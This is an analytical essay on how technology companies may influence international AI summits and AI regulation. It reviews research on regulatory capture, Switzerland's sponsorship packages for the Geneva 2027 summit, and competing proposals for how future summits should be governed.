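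Some people who work on AI safety accept part of this argument. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Transformer that the field had not done a good job of including poorer countries in its discussions. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed, and used the summit to help launch a research network on AI safety for those countries. A summit can therefore address both access and safety. People in poorer countries also need protection from the faulty welfare systems that Amnesty described, so putting development first does not explain why the declaration leaves out rights.

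The more practical objection is that a large summit cannot settle anything difficult. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started. Lucia Velasco asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far from developing such systems. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* argues that Bletchley, though exclusive, came closest to concrete requirements for companies and brought AI's advocates face to face with their critics. A few critics in a small room with ministers may have had a better chance of influencing them than the participants in hundreds of sessions elsewhere in a conference centre.

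But the wider agenda did not achieve many of its own goals either. The declaration contains no money for access and no mention of Guterres's fund. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports policy researcher Marília Maciel's view that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives instead of firm political commitments.

### Whose words were "sovereignty" and "democratisation"?

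The journalist Karen Hao told the summit that corporate control over how people talk about AI was one of its biggest risks. Alanoca and Okolo make a similar argument about "sovereignty", which they think becomes a marketing opportunity when governments build on proprietary systems they cannot audit. Hickok and colleagues add that the White House and US AI companies increasingly use the language of democracy and sovereignty to sell American products as an alternative to Chinese ones.

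According to Sinha, India had talked about digital sovereignty long before the term became fashionable, in disputes over data, online content and competition. "Democratisation" was also a government slogan, and companies invented neither term for the summit. ISAS, the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, describes democratisation as partly a hedge against rules written by rich countries, and a way to signal that governance need not mean restrictive regulation. That second meaning suits companies very well.

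In New Delhi, people used "sovereignty" to mean different things. In the declaration it means a state's right to make its own decisions. Lula used the idea to argue against dependence on large technology companies. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and offered American systems for other countries to build on. The Asia Group's list of deals includes a "sovereign" supercomputer for India from G42, an Emirati company, with chips from the American firm Cerebras.

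Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argued in his keynote that every government and hospital running AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". He had a commercial interest in that argument, since Mistral sells an alternative to American models. But the argument became somewhat stronger four months later, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

According to Sinha, India has often announced tough measures on digital sovereignty and then withdrawn them after lobbying and international pressure, most notably from the United States. On this account, companies and the US government had considerable influence over what "sovereignty" meant in practice, even though governments chose the term.

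## What research on industry influence shows

Most of the evidence about the summits comes from single episodes, such as a meeting in Downing Street or a former minister's shares in Mistral, but academics have also looked for patterns across many cases. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) classified 100 news articles about AI regulation, most of them published around the first three summits. They found 249 instances of "capture mechanisms", the tactics and relationships through which companies can turn regulation to their own advantage.

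The seven researchers, most of them at universities in Ireland, the United States, the Netherlands and Scotland, openly argue that policymakers should treat corporate capture of AI regulation as an emergency. The Dublin laboratory that led the study has several philanthropic funders, including the AI Collaborative, whose head, Martin Tisné, was a French envoy for the Paris summit.

### The 27 mechanisms

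Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They compared their findings with earlier research on capture, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and sorted the mechanisms of capture into five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy (4) | Lobbying; private meetings outside the channels that lobbying rules cover; political donations; economic threats against a government |
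| Conflicting involvement (3) | Moving between government and industry (the "revolving door"); helping to write rules without a legal mandate; officials owning stakes in companies they oversee |
| Market influence (4) | Setting standards through a consortium; setting them through a monopoly; recruiting small firms to oppose a policy; economic threats against competitors |
| Elusion of law (6) | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting them; relocating labour or development; moving to places with weak rules; retaliating against whistleblowers or authorities; bribery |
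| Influence on knowledge and debate (10) | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; public campaigns; hype; complaining of unfair rules; playing down harms; unscientific studies; claiming to be ethical without acting on it; governments adopting industry's framing; passing off private interests as public ones |

This list is much broader than Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, which requires a policy outcome against the public interest. A company that ignores copyright law may have done something wrong, but it hasn't necessarily influenced a policymaker. Lobbying counts as a mechanism even if the rule the company wants would benefit the public.

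Two of the labels, hyping technology and playing down harms, can also apply to opposite messages. The first covers companies that make unsupported claims about what their technology can do, and the second covers companies that dismiss its dangers. Coders could apply the first to executives who warned of extinction in 2023 and the second to executives who called for optimism in 2025, recording a capture mechanism in both cases.

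The label for governments that adopt industry's framing is the hardest to apply to the summits. It covers officials who repeat industry's preferred positions and ignore the alternatives. But Britain called its policy "pro-innovation" months before Bletchley, and France had wanted AI companies of its own since at least 2018. When an article quotes a minister praising innovation, readers can't tell whether companies persuaded the minister or the minister had always thought so.

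### How the researchers chose the articles

Birhane and colleagues used two sets of articles, and the difference between them turned out to matter a great deal.

The smaller set was a random sample of 25 from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. Members had picked those articles because they were about regulation and capture, so even a random sample of them was not representative of news about AI.

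For the larger set, the researchers searched Google News for "artificial intelligence policy" together with "usa", "eu" or "uk". The searches covered October 2023 to February 2024, April to June 2024, and January to March 2025, and produced 24,629 results. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only articles from Reuters, which had ranked as the most reliable source in an analysis of 11,520 news sites. They then kept headlines containing at least one of 17 terms, which left 683 articles. They read those headlines for relevance, kept 181 articles and sampled 75 of them: 26 from the first period, 16 from the second and 33 from the third.

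Eight of the 17 headline terms are names of technology companies, and two more are "Musk" and "CEO". The others include "summit", "AI Act" and "antitrust". An article was therefore more likely to be selected if its headline named a company. That is a sensible way to find examples of corporate behaviour, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is in AI policy news generally.

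### What they found

The 75 Reuters articles contained 170 of the 249 instances, and the 25 chosen articles contained the other 79. Eleven of the Reuters articles had no capture mechanism. Articles averaged about two mechanisms in the first two periods and about three in the period around the Paris summit.

The ten most frequent mechanisms made up half of all instances. All ten concerned public debate, direct influence on policy, or elusion of law, which here meant breaking or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws.

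The two sets differed widely on some classic forms of influence. Lobbying appeared in ten of the chosen articles (40%) but only two of the Reuters ones (3%). The revolving door appeared in 24% of the chosen articles and 5% of the Reuters ones. Of the ten revolving-door cases, six were American, three British and one French. Neither figure for lobbying reliably shows how common it is, because the chosen articles came from people interested in capture and a news agency rarely gets to see private lobbying.

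The researchers also recorded the arguments used to justify industry's position. They found at least one in 49 of the 100 articles and grouped them into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind in an AI race, came third. Competitiveness appeared in 12 articles and complaints about inconsistent rules in seven. Less common arguments included that lawmakers don't understand the technology, that regulation limits people's freedoms, and that companies can regulate themselves.

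None of the 11 types is a warning about catastrophe. Although the first period includes Bletchley, where critics accused companies of using talk of extinction to steer governments, nearly all the arguments in these articles are reasons for weaker or later rules. They fit the complaint about Paris, that commercial interests pushed safety aside, much better than the complaint about Bletchley. But this is only weak evidence against the Bletchley complaint, because coders looking for arguments against regulation might not have recorded warnings about extinction.

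### One article through the coding

Two team members read each article separately. Each chose a category and one or more mechanisms, copied out the supporting passages, and paraphrased any argument used to justify industry's position. They then compared their answers and agreed on a final list.

One of the articles, by the European technology news site Sifted, covered Mistral's search for defence contracts. Mistral had just formed a partnership with the German defence company Helsing, which they announced at the Paris summit, according to Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026). A source close to Mistral told Sifted that the partnership was partly meant to build closer ties with the German government.

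One annotator labelled this as economic coercion of a government, a category under direct influence on policy. The definition then covered using economic advantage to change a government's position, and a company that makes itself useful to a country's defence industry may gain some influence there. The other annotator did not apply the label. The team discussed it and decided that coercion should require an explicit threat. Mistral had not threatened anyone, so they dropped the label.

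That was surely the right decision, but another reader could have found other mechanisms in the same article. The source also spoke of "a big push" to show that Europe would not settle for second place behind the United States, which sounds like an appeal to the national interest. According to the article, a start-up also let a military agency use its AI and got access to defence ministry officials in return. That could count as private access to policymakers, or simply as the way a military customer works with a supplier.

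Such disagreements were common. Before discussion, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles. They shared at least one mechanism on another 44 and none on the remaining 35. Exact agreement was hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from and no fixed number per article. But the 35 articles with no overlap are worrying, because both annotators were trained and used the same definitions.

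Birhane and colleagues attribute the disagreements to missed evidence, different readings of the same passage, and misunderstood definitions. Discussion can fix missed evidence and misunderstood definitions fairly well. When two readers interpret a passage differently, the final label depends on which reader was more persuasive, so another pair might have reached a total well above or below 249.

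### News about AI policy is not news about the summits

The Dublin team's summary of the study describes all 100 articles as published around four events: the three summits and the EU's negotiations on the AI Act. The paper describes this date-based selection for only the 75 Reuters articles. Those articles did not have to mention a summit, so one about an antitrust case or a copyright dispute could qualify if it was published in the right months.

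The first period is the hardest to connect to a summit. It lasted five months, while the Bletchley summit lasted two days, and it included the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, when companies had a binding law to contest. Any lobbying reported in those months is at least as likely to have been about the Act as about the summit. The search terms also named the United States, the EU and Britain but not South Korea, which hosted the second summit.

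For the same reason, the rise from two mechanisms per article to three does not show that companies had more influence in Paris than at Bletchley. The third period began in the month Donald Trump returned to office and gave Elon Musk a role in his government, and DeepSeek's cheap model was in the news at the time. "Musk" and "DeepSeek" were both among the headline terms. The change of government in Washington could account for much of the increase. The averages are also uncertain because the second period had only 16 articles.

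The researchers call their study descriptive and say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They warn that their sample may be biased and recommend studying more news outlets in more countries. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a member of the team acknowledged that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, though the former "certainly seems to hint at the latter".

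News reports have a further weakness as evidence, because journalists depend on companies too. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted and no civil society voice was among the top 25. In the New York Times, technology companies accounted for 67% of quotations and civil society for 6%. This could bias the results either way, because reporters who rely on companies may miss their lobbying but will also print many corporate arguments, which the coders then count.

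For the debate about the summits, the most useful part of the study is probably its list of mechanisms, which researchers could apply to the summits' own papers. The existing counts of guests at Bletchley and session organisers in New Delhi are cruder, but they measure the summits themselves.

### What 17 interviews add

Wei and colleagues relied instead on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They held them in January and February 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The study was about American policy, but three of those ten interviews were with people at EU think tanks and one was with an expert at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working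 for a company that develops general-purpose models.

They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table below lists the six that came up most often, each with its closest parallel in the history of the summits.

| Channel | Interviews | How it could work at a summit | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies supply the definitions, risks and model policies that a host starts from | Existing company policies became the model for the Seoul promises |
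| Advocacy | 13 | Executives meet ministers privately | The Downing Street meeting; Modi's round table |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers whom hosts consult | Google's donations to Bengio's institute |
| Information management | 9 | Companies decide which models and test results governments see | The British institute's uneven access to new models |
| Status | 7 | Leaders defer to executives they admire | Sunak's conversation with Musk |
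| Media capture | 7 | Companies own outlets, pay for coverage or co-host media events | Musk's own platform carried that conversation |

The cases in the last column show that industry had an opportunity to exert influence. In some of them, that influence may have failed, or industry may have been influenced instead, as Bengio's warnings about AI suggest.

Agenda-setting and status seem especially well suited to summits. A summit produces no law, so companies have most to gain by affecting which problems ministers consider important. It also gives politicians a chance to appear beside famous executives, and one interviewee thought elected officials who want to be near "the cool tech CEO" might copy the CEO's views. Some other mechanisms fit less well. Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee, and a summit has few formal procedures to obstruct.

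A policy executive at an EU think tank said the very early stage, before anyone has drafted a law, is potentially the most important. The same seems true of summits, since the hosts settled the wording at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi before the main meetings.

One interviewee also said that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", so companies may not need to buy opinions to have influence. A researcher who has always feared losing control of AI could be sincere and still owe a seat at a summit partly to a company that found those fears convenient. Evidence that the researcher was sincere or took no money would not rule this out.

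Wei and colleagues also report that industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year. At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, companies and related organisations had only about a third of the places. Lobbyists, meetings and invitations are different things, but the comparison suggests that the summits' formal guest lists favoured industry less than everyday policymaking does. It also suggests that a company unhappy with its place at a summit had many other ways to reach officials.

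Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about industry's influence. This is consistent with the 249 instances in the news study, because Birhane and colleagues recorded conduct regardless of its result. The interviewees were judging whether policy had turned out against the public interest, at a time when the United States had hardly any rules for such models.

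The interview sample was also small and not random, and people shown a list of mechanisms may mention ones they would not have thought of themselves. The figures show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it works. The researchers also warn that capture in international institutions may differ greatly from capture in the United States.

### Does talk of safety help companies avoid rules?

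Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety work can persuade regulators that they don't need to write a law. Both are affiliated with a Berkeley centre that works on making AI safe, so they are not hostile to the field. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about how developers designed file-sharing networks to get round copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing the law, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge think that persuading regulators through safety work is another way of changing the law.

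Their main example is a loop in the testing of AI models. A company says its tests are rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, and promises to add safeguards if that happens. Regulators can then treat the promise as a reason to hold back. But the company says too that the science of testing is young, so a detailed law would be premature and governments should help develop the science first. Companies, universities and state institutes then do more research, which makes the tests look more authoritative and strengthens the case for relying on promises.

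Companies have made both halves of the argument in writing. OpenAI describes its tests as "science-backed", and it told American officials in 2023 that the evaluation of AI risks was "nascent". In its 2024 comments on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

This describes well how the Seoul promises, in which companies set their own thresholds, could have delayed legislation. Yew and Judge add that a state institute that keeps its results confidential may end up reassuring the public about a private system of safety.

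But the companies' argument might be correct. If nobody can yet measure a risk reliably, a law that requires one fixed test could do harm. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their evidence consists mainly of what companies said and what policymakers later did, so it does not establish whether the companies influenced the policymakers. The EU and California have since written safety frameworks into law, so the loop did not prevent regulation everywhere.

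Companies have also obtained exemptions without mentioning safety. In its response to an early draft of the EU's AI Act, Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software because it was "critically important to AI innovation". The final act exempts open-source systems, except for certain uses such as high-risk ones. So companies could have argued persuasively against regulation by appealing to innovation, the most common argument in the news study, even if governments had never taken up catastrophic risk.

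### Or does it help them write the rules?

Other writers worry that safety arguments will produce too much regulation of the wrong kind. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues in a 2025 paper in the journal AI & Society that safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture, because powerful established companies can exploit them for economic or political advantage. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a similar case using the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. R Street casts people who sincerely worry about AI as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers.

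This theory and Yew and Judge's lead to different predictions. If companies talk about safety to avoid rules, they should oppose strict laws, but if they want rules that shut out competitors, they should support such laws, at least where smaller firms would struggle to comply. A company might do each at different times, but someone who accuses it of both should be able to name the laws it opposed and those it backed.

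The interviews give more support to the first theory. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One pointed out that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since few newcomers could afford that. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private. These views date from early 2024, before any of the laws on frontier models had taken effect. Cheaper models such as DeepSeek's have since made competition from newcomers more plausible.

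Other critics worry more about who becomes close to government than about what the rules say. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that interest in existential risk strengthened governments' ties with the industry, because most safety work was voluntary and led by companies. It gives the example of Scale AI, which worked with the American safety institute on evaluating models. Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, accepts that AI should be safe but fears a bureaucracy of audits and tests that never questions how companies collect data. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also worried that technical discussions favour companies and leave out groups without engineers.

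That concern applies to Bletchley, where the organisers wanted guests who had already thought about frontier AI. It is weaker as an argument about safety in general, because a ministry testing hiring software for bias also needs technical staff and access to the companies' systems, and could become just as dependent on the companies.

### Accusations of capture can serve companies too

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies opposed to regulation benefit when officials dismiss safety rules as a plot by big firms. It recommends equal scepticism towards companies that lobby for rules and those that lobby against them. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, and list the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta's Yann LeCun among the critics whose warnings seem to match their own interests. Vance's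 speech in Paris shows how useful the accusation can be to a government that wants fewer rules.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper and colleagues, discusses people who want strong evidence of a risk before governments commit to strict rules. Casper and colleagues warn against treating these people as a uniform group, since they include researchers and policymakers who often disagree with each other. But Yew and Judge read the paper as showing how a demand for evidence can delay regulation, much as it did with tobacco and climate change.

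A high standard of proof delays rules on catastrophic risks the most. Researchers can document a biased algorithm by studying the people it has already harmed, but nobody can offer that kind of evidence for a loss of control that has not happened. A company that wanted to avoid rules on catastrophic risks would have had good reason to ask for more evidence, and little reason to tell governments that its products might cause human extinction.

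## Geneva 2027 and the proposed rules for companies

Switzerland is asking companies to sponsor the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Birhane and colleagues count event sponsorship among their 27 mechanisms of capture. The Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, said in its press release of 12 August 2026, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, that "financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". It named no sponsors and did not explain how it would enforce this rule.

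### Why the summit needs sponsors

The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs. Britain spent about 43 million on Bletchley and France about 11 million on Paris, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) released under the country's transparency law.

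The summit depended on outside money from the start. By June 2025 the ministries had found 3.4 million francs, including staff time, of the 5 million they then expected it to cost. They told the Federal Council that Switzerland could not hold the summit unless somebody covered the rest by the end of the year. By December they had pledges of 2.5 million francs from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions, 70% of it in writing. They did not break the sum down by source, so the companies' share is unknown.

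Cost is also why Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, the newspaper Blick reported. The ministries had estimated that security and protocol for leaders would add several million francs, whereas Geneva routinely handles ministers' conferences. They accepted that a leaders' summit attracts more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller in a country without a powerful president.

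As a side effect of the decision, executives will have fewer chances to be photographed with presidents, because Geneva will have no leaders' day like the one in New Delhi, from which the organisers excluded civil society. Executives can still meet the ministers who negotiate the text.

### What the ministries offered sponsors

Before the New Delhi summit, the two ministries drew up four sponsorship packages.

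| Package | Minimum payment | Part in the programme | Places at the core summit | Social events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 250,000 francs | A panel seat in the official programme; its own event in the fringe programme | 6, two of them VIP | 2 places at a VIP dinner for top executives, 4 at a reception |
| Silver | 75,000 francs | Its own event in the fringe programme | 4 | 4 places at the reception |
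| Bronze | 25,000 francs | None | 2 | 2 places at the reception |
| Light | 5,000 francs | None | 1 | 1 place at the reception |

The core summit is by invitation only. In a brochure for potential partners, the ministries advertised access to the most influential decision-makers, depending on the level of partnership, and the chance to build "privileged" relationships with opinion leaders.

The gold package is hard to reconcile with the August 2026 rule that companies' money should have no influence on the official agenda, because a company that pays 250,000 francs gets a speaker into the official programme. The government may have changed the packages since. It could also argue that panellists don't choose the panel's subject, and that companies spoke at earlier summits without paying for a package. That is a fair distinction, but a paid seat leaves one fewer for others, and few charities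 could afford a price that is trivial for a large AI developer.

The known safeguards mostly concern who may sponsor the summit. The two ministries promised to treat all interested parties equally, required sponsors to have a sufficient connection with Switzerland, and approached Swiss organisations first. A foreign company with Swiss operations could presumably qualify, and IBM and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom were among the first to express interest. But the same ministries raise the money and prepare the programme, and their plans don't include an outside body to check that they keep the two tasks separate.

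No list of sponsors appears to be public. When the government announced in January 2026 that it had secured the funding, IT Magazine's *Bund stellt Finanzierung für Genfer KI-Gipfel 2027 sicher* (2026) noted that the outside contributors were still unnamed. The association digitalswitzerland, which the ministries count as part of the private sector, has since called itself an "official partner". The packages allow sponsors to use that title, but its use does not prove that digitalswitzerland paid.

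The association digitalswitzerland wrote in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) that as an official partner it "is able to contribute directly to shaping it". In context, the last "it" could mean the summit or the wider debate about AI in Switzerland. If the association meant the summit, its understanding of partnership differs from the government's. The association is also planning a large side event and a 23-point action plan for Swiss AI, and the rule would not prevent either.

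The rule would be much easier to check if the government published the sponsors' names, the amounts, the contracts and the reasons for choosing each panel. It could do this before the summit, while critics still have time to object.

### Who chose the priorities?

The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Both resemble goals in the ministries' paper of June 2025, which were to showcase Swiss AI, help businesses adopt it, strengthen Geneva as a centre of diplomacy, and protect human dignity. The ministries had not discussed specific payments with any company by then. The government therefore probably did not set the priorities in exchange for sponsorship, although companies had already told the ministries that they were interested.

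The details are more open to influence. The ministries put off choosing topics until after the New Delhi summit, when they already had most of the outside money. Under the brochure's timetable, working groups were to start planning the programme in September 2026 with sponsors (which the brochure calls "partners") and other stakeholders.

Fabiola Gianotti coordinates the preparations as the government's delegate. She is to help position the summit, bring in senior participants and suggest initiatives. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025. Her career has been in publicly funded science, whereas the organisers of Bletchley and Paris came largely from technology investment and telecoms. But the Federal Council set the strategic direction at the meeting where it appointed her, and the communications ministry still leads the work.

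According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told digitalswitzerland's forum in September that the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. He expected business and research to provide the "innovation" half of the motto and the state to deal with "trust".

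At the same event, Rösti wanted companies to write many of the guidelines for trustworthy AI themselves. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) also quotes his worry that too much regulation could keep firms away from Switzerland. He accepts some binding rules, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Switzerland signed in 2025, but otherwise wants the state to do as little as necessary.

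Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members of the lower house from every parliamentary group wanted the Geneva summit to concentrate on global AI risks. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues had put forward a motion that would require the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government shared some of the concern but rejected the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still vote for it.

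This is a rare case of a host publicly rejecting a formal proposal that a summit work towards binding rules. It supports the view that host governments have their own reasons for keeping the summits voluntary. But Rösti's fear of driving companies away gives them influence even if they never ask him for anything, and a rule about sponsorship cannot remove that influence.

### Consultation on a small budget

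The ministries have consulted more openly than Britain did before Bletchley. By December 2025 they had received over 80 suggestions for topics from federal offices and outside groups, partly through a platform open to everyone. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can also take part in the "Road to Geneva" preparatory events, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

On 1 April 2026 two Swiss ambassadors and the founder of ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, moderated the first pre-event, an invitation-only round table in Zurich (ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* (2026)). The participants came from government, academia, industry and civil society. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), the report on the event, recorded "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles and do not implement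 them. It also suggested better regulatory incentives to attract investors to Swiss inventions, so its suggestions were not limited to restraints on industry.

In July, Rösti spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chairs this year. He called for processes in which all groups have a real part and for AI firmly based on human rights, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu les 21 et*. He also said Switzerland would use the Geneva summit to press for developing countries to take part in AI.

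The money for this is modest. In a draft budget of December 2025, the ministries set aside 30,000 francs for the expenses of important outside speakers and panellists, and 85,000 for meetings of about five working groups. They planned to spend 375,000 on lunches and coffee for around 2,200 people. Alanoca and Okolo want real support for participants who face visa problems and Geneva's high prices. Unless the final budget is very different, most of that support will have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from companies.

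### Company speakers at AI for Good

The summit will take place back to back with the AI for Good Global Summit, which the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has held every year since 2017. Alanoca and Okolo accuse that event of "corporate capture" too. They write that almost half of the 2025 speakers came from technology companies, and that speakers such as Abeba Birhane, who led the news study of capture, faced censorship on critical topics like AI's effects on society.

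The share of speakers alone is not strong evidence, because AI for Good is largely a showcase for applications, many of them built by companies. The 2026 programme included more than 100 demonstrations. Rösti praised AI for Good for demonstrating practical uses rather than merely debating the technology, according to NDTV (2026). The complaint about censorship is more serious, because it concerns what an invited critic was allowed to say.

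Holding the two events together saves Switzerland money but creates a gap in the sponsorship rule. The ministries suggested that AI for Good could serve as the summit's fringe programme, and expected to put the sponsors' stands in its exhibition. Slides in ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) show that AI for Good has its own diamond, gold and silver sponsors, but the Swiss rule covers only the Geneva AI Summit. A company could therefore follow the rule and still pay for a prominent place at an event that many of the same officials will attend that week.

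### Two plans for the whole series

Companies can gain influence in ways other than sponsorship, and two groups have proposed permanent rules on who takes part and who sets the agenda. In the Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summit into Track 1, on the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2, on AI in the public interest. Hickok and colleagues instead want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

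| Question | Velasco and colleagues | Hickok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where do companies sit? | Leading developers join Track 1, as observers if only countries can be members | In mixed sessions with governments and civil society |
| Where does civil society sit? | Mainly in the broader Track 2 | In mixed sessions, with a part in setting the agenda and making decisions |
| Who sets the agenda? | Track 1 countries for their track, following a multi-year plan; the host for Track 2 | Governments together with other participants, over several years |
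| Who provides continuity? | A small core team that stays from one summit to the next | A central secretariat or coordinating body |
| Who follows up promises? | Officials at meetings between summits | A formal system of monitoring |

The two plans are more alike than their authors' outlooks would suggest. Both would reduce the host's freedom, give the series the permanent staff it lacks, and check whether governments and companies keep their promises. They differ mainly on who should be present when governments discuss the most capable models.

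Google DeepMind, which employed two of the memo's authors, would probably get a place in Track 1. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, helped to organise the Bletchley summit. The memo carries a disclaimer that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so Yoshua Bengio, another author, may not support a seat for the companies. Hickok and her co-authors also have a stake in their plan. They work at the Global Network Initiative and a university centre in Delhi, which both organise the kind of consultation they want governments to take seriously.

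### The Paris safety dispute under each plan

The Paris statement left out the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, and the panel on Bengio's report ended up at a side event.

Under the Oxford plan, France could not easily have dropped the subject, because a committee of Track 1 countries would have set that part of the agenda and officials would have met between the summits to review progress on the thresholds. Bengio's report would have been an obvious topic for the main track. Developers would also have been there, and could have explained what they were able to measure, but they could also have argued for keeping the thresholds they had set themselves.

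The final statement might still have been weak, because under the memo hosts make the final decision on what their summit produces. The United States would also have been in Track 1, and its government had just turned against AI regulation. The plan would probably have saved the discussion, but it might not have produced any thresholds.

Under Hickok and colleagues' plan, civil society would have had a say before the text was settled on 7 February. The Future of Life Institute, which urged countries not to sign, could have asked for stronger language on safety while governments were still drafting. A secretariat could have reported that the promise made in Seoul was unfulfilled. If the process had been as transparent as Hickok and colleagues want, the public might also have learned whether any company asked for the changes to the programme.

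But the critics would not have all agreed, since some had welcomed the move away from existential threats. Mixed sessions might have improved the paragraph on rights without adding substance to the one on safety. The sessions would have helped most by forcing the organisers to explain their choices.

### What each plan would cost

The Oxford plan should be faster. Its Track 1 could consist of 15 countries, the EU and a handful of companies, a group small enough to negotiate in detail. Hickok and colleagues' plan needs time to collect contributions, combine them and settle disagreements, while AI models change every few months. Both plans also include a multi-year agenda, which could go out of date.

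Track 1 would give governments direct access to people who know the unreleased models, which matters while most governments have no legal right to the information. But with few independent experts present, officials could struggle to tell a technical limit from a commercial preference. Mixed sessions would bring in evidence about harms that developers may not see or want to discuss, but companies might say less in front of critics as well as competitors. Holding closed technical briefings first and mixed policy sessions afterward would avoid some of these problems, if governments did not settle the policy in the briefings.

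The Oxford plan is weakest on legitimacy. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a selective group may look exclusive, and their list of possible members includes no African or Latin American country. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit but would be left in Track 2. Switzerland is not on the list either, although under the memo's rules only Track 1 countries could bid to host.

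Hickok and colleagues' plan has a broader claim to represent the people affected by AI, but they do not say in their article who would choose the civil society participants. Democratic governments answer to voters, while a charity answers to its members or donors. Civil society groups can also depend on company money. If they help make decisions as well as give advice, they should disclose their funding, as summit sponsors should.

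### The Emirates in 2028

Geneva's results will pass to the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit. Rösti wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments can develop further at the 2028 summit. The Swiss ministries describe an informal group of the past, present and next hosts, similar to the one in the Oxford memo, so the Emirates may already have some say in the 2027 summit. Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the Emirates had announced they would co-host the Geneva summit, but that this was unconfirmed. The Swiss government did not mention a co-host when it set out its plans in August.

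The United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, has a much larger stake in the industry than Switzerland does. It made the largest investment pledge in Paris, and its state-backed Technology Innovation Institute was among the Seoul signatories that still had no safety framework at the end of 2025. If the summits adopt a system for tracking promises, the UAE will have to report on an institute it funds. Keeping sponsors away from the agenda would do little about that conflict of interest, because the government itself is the investor.
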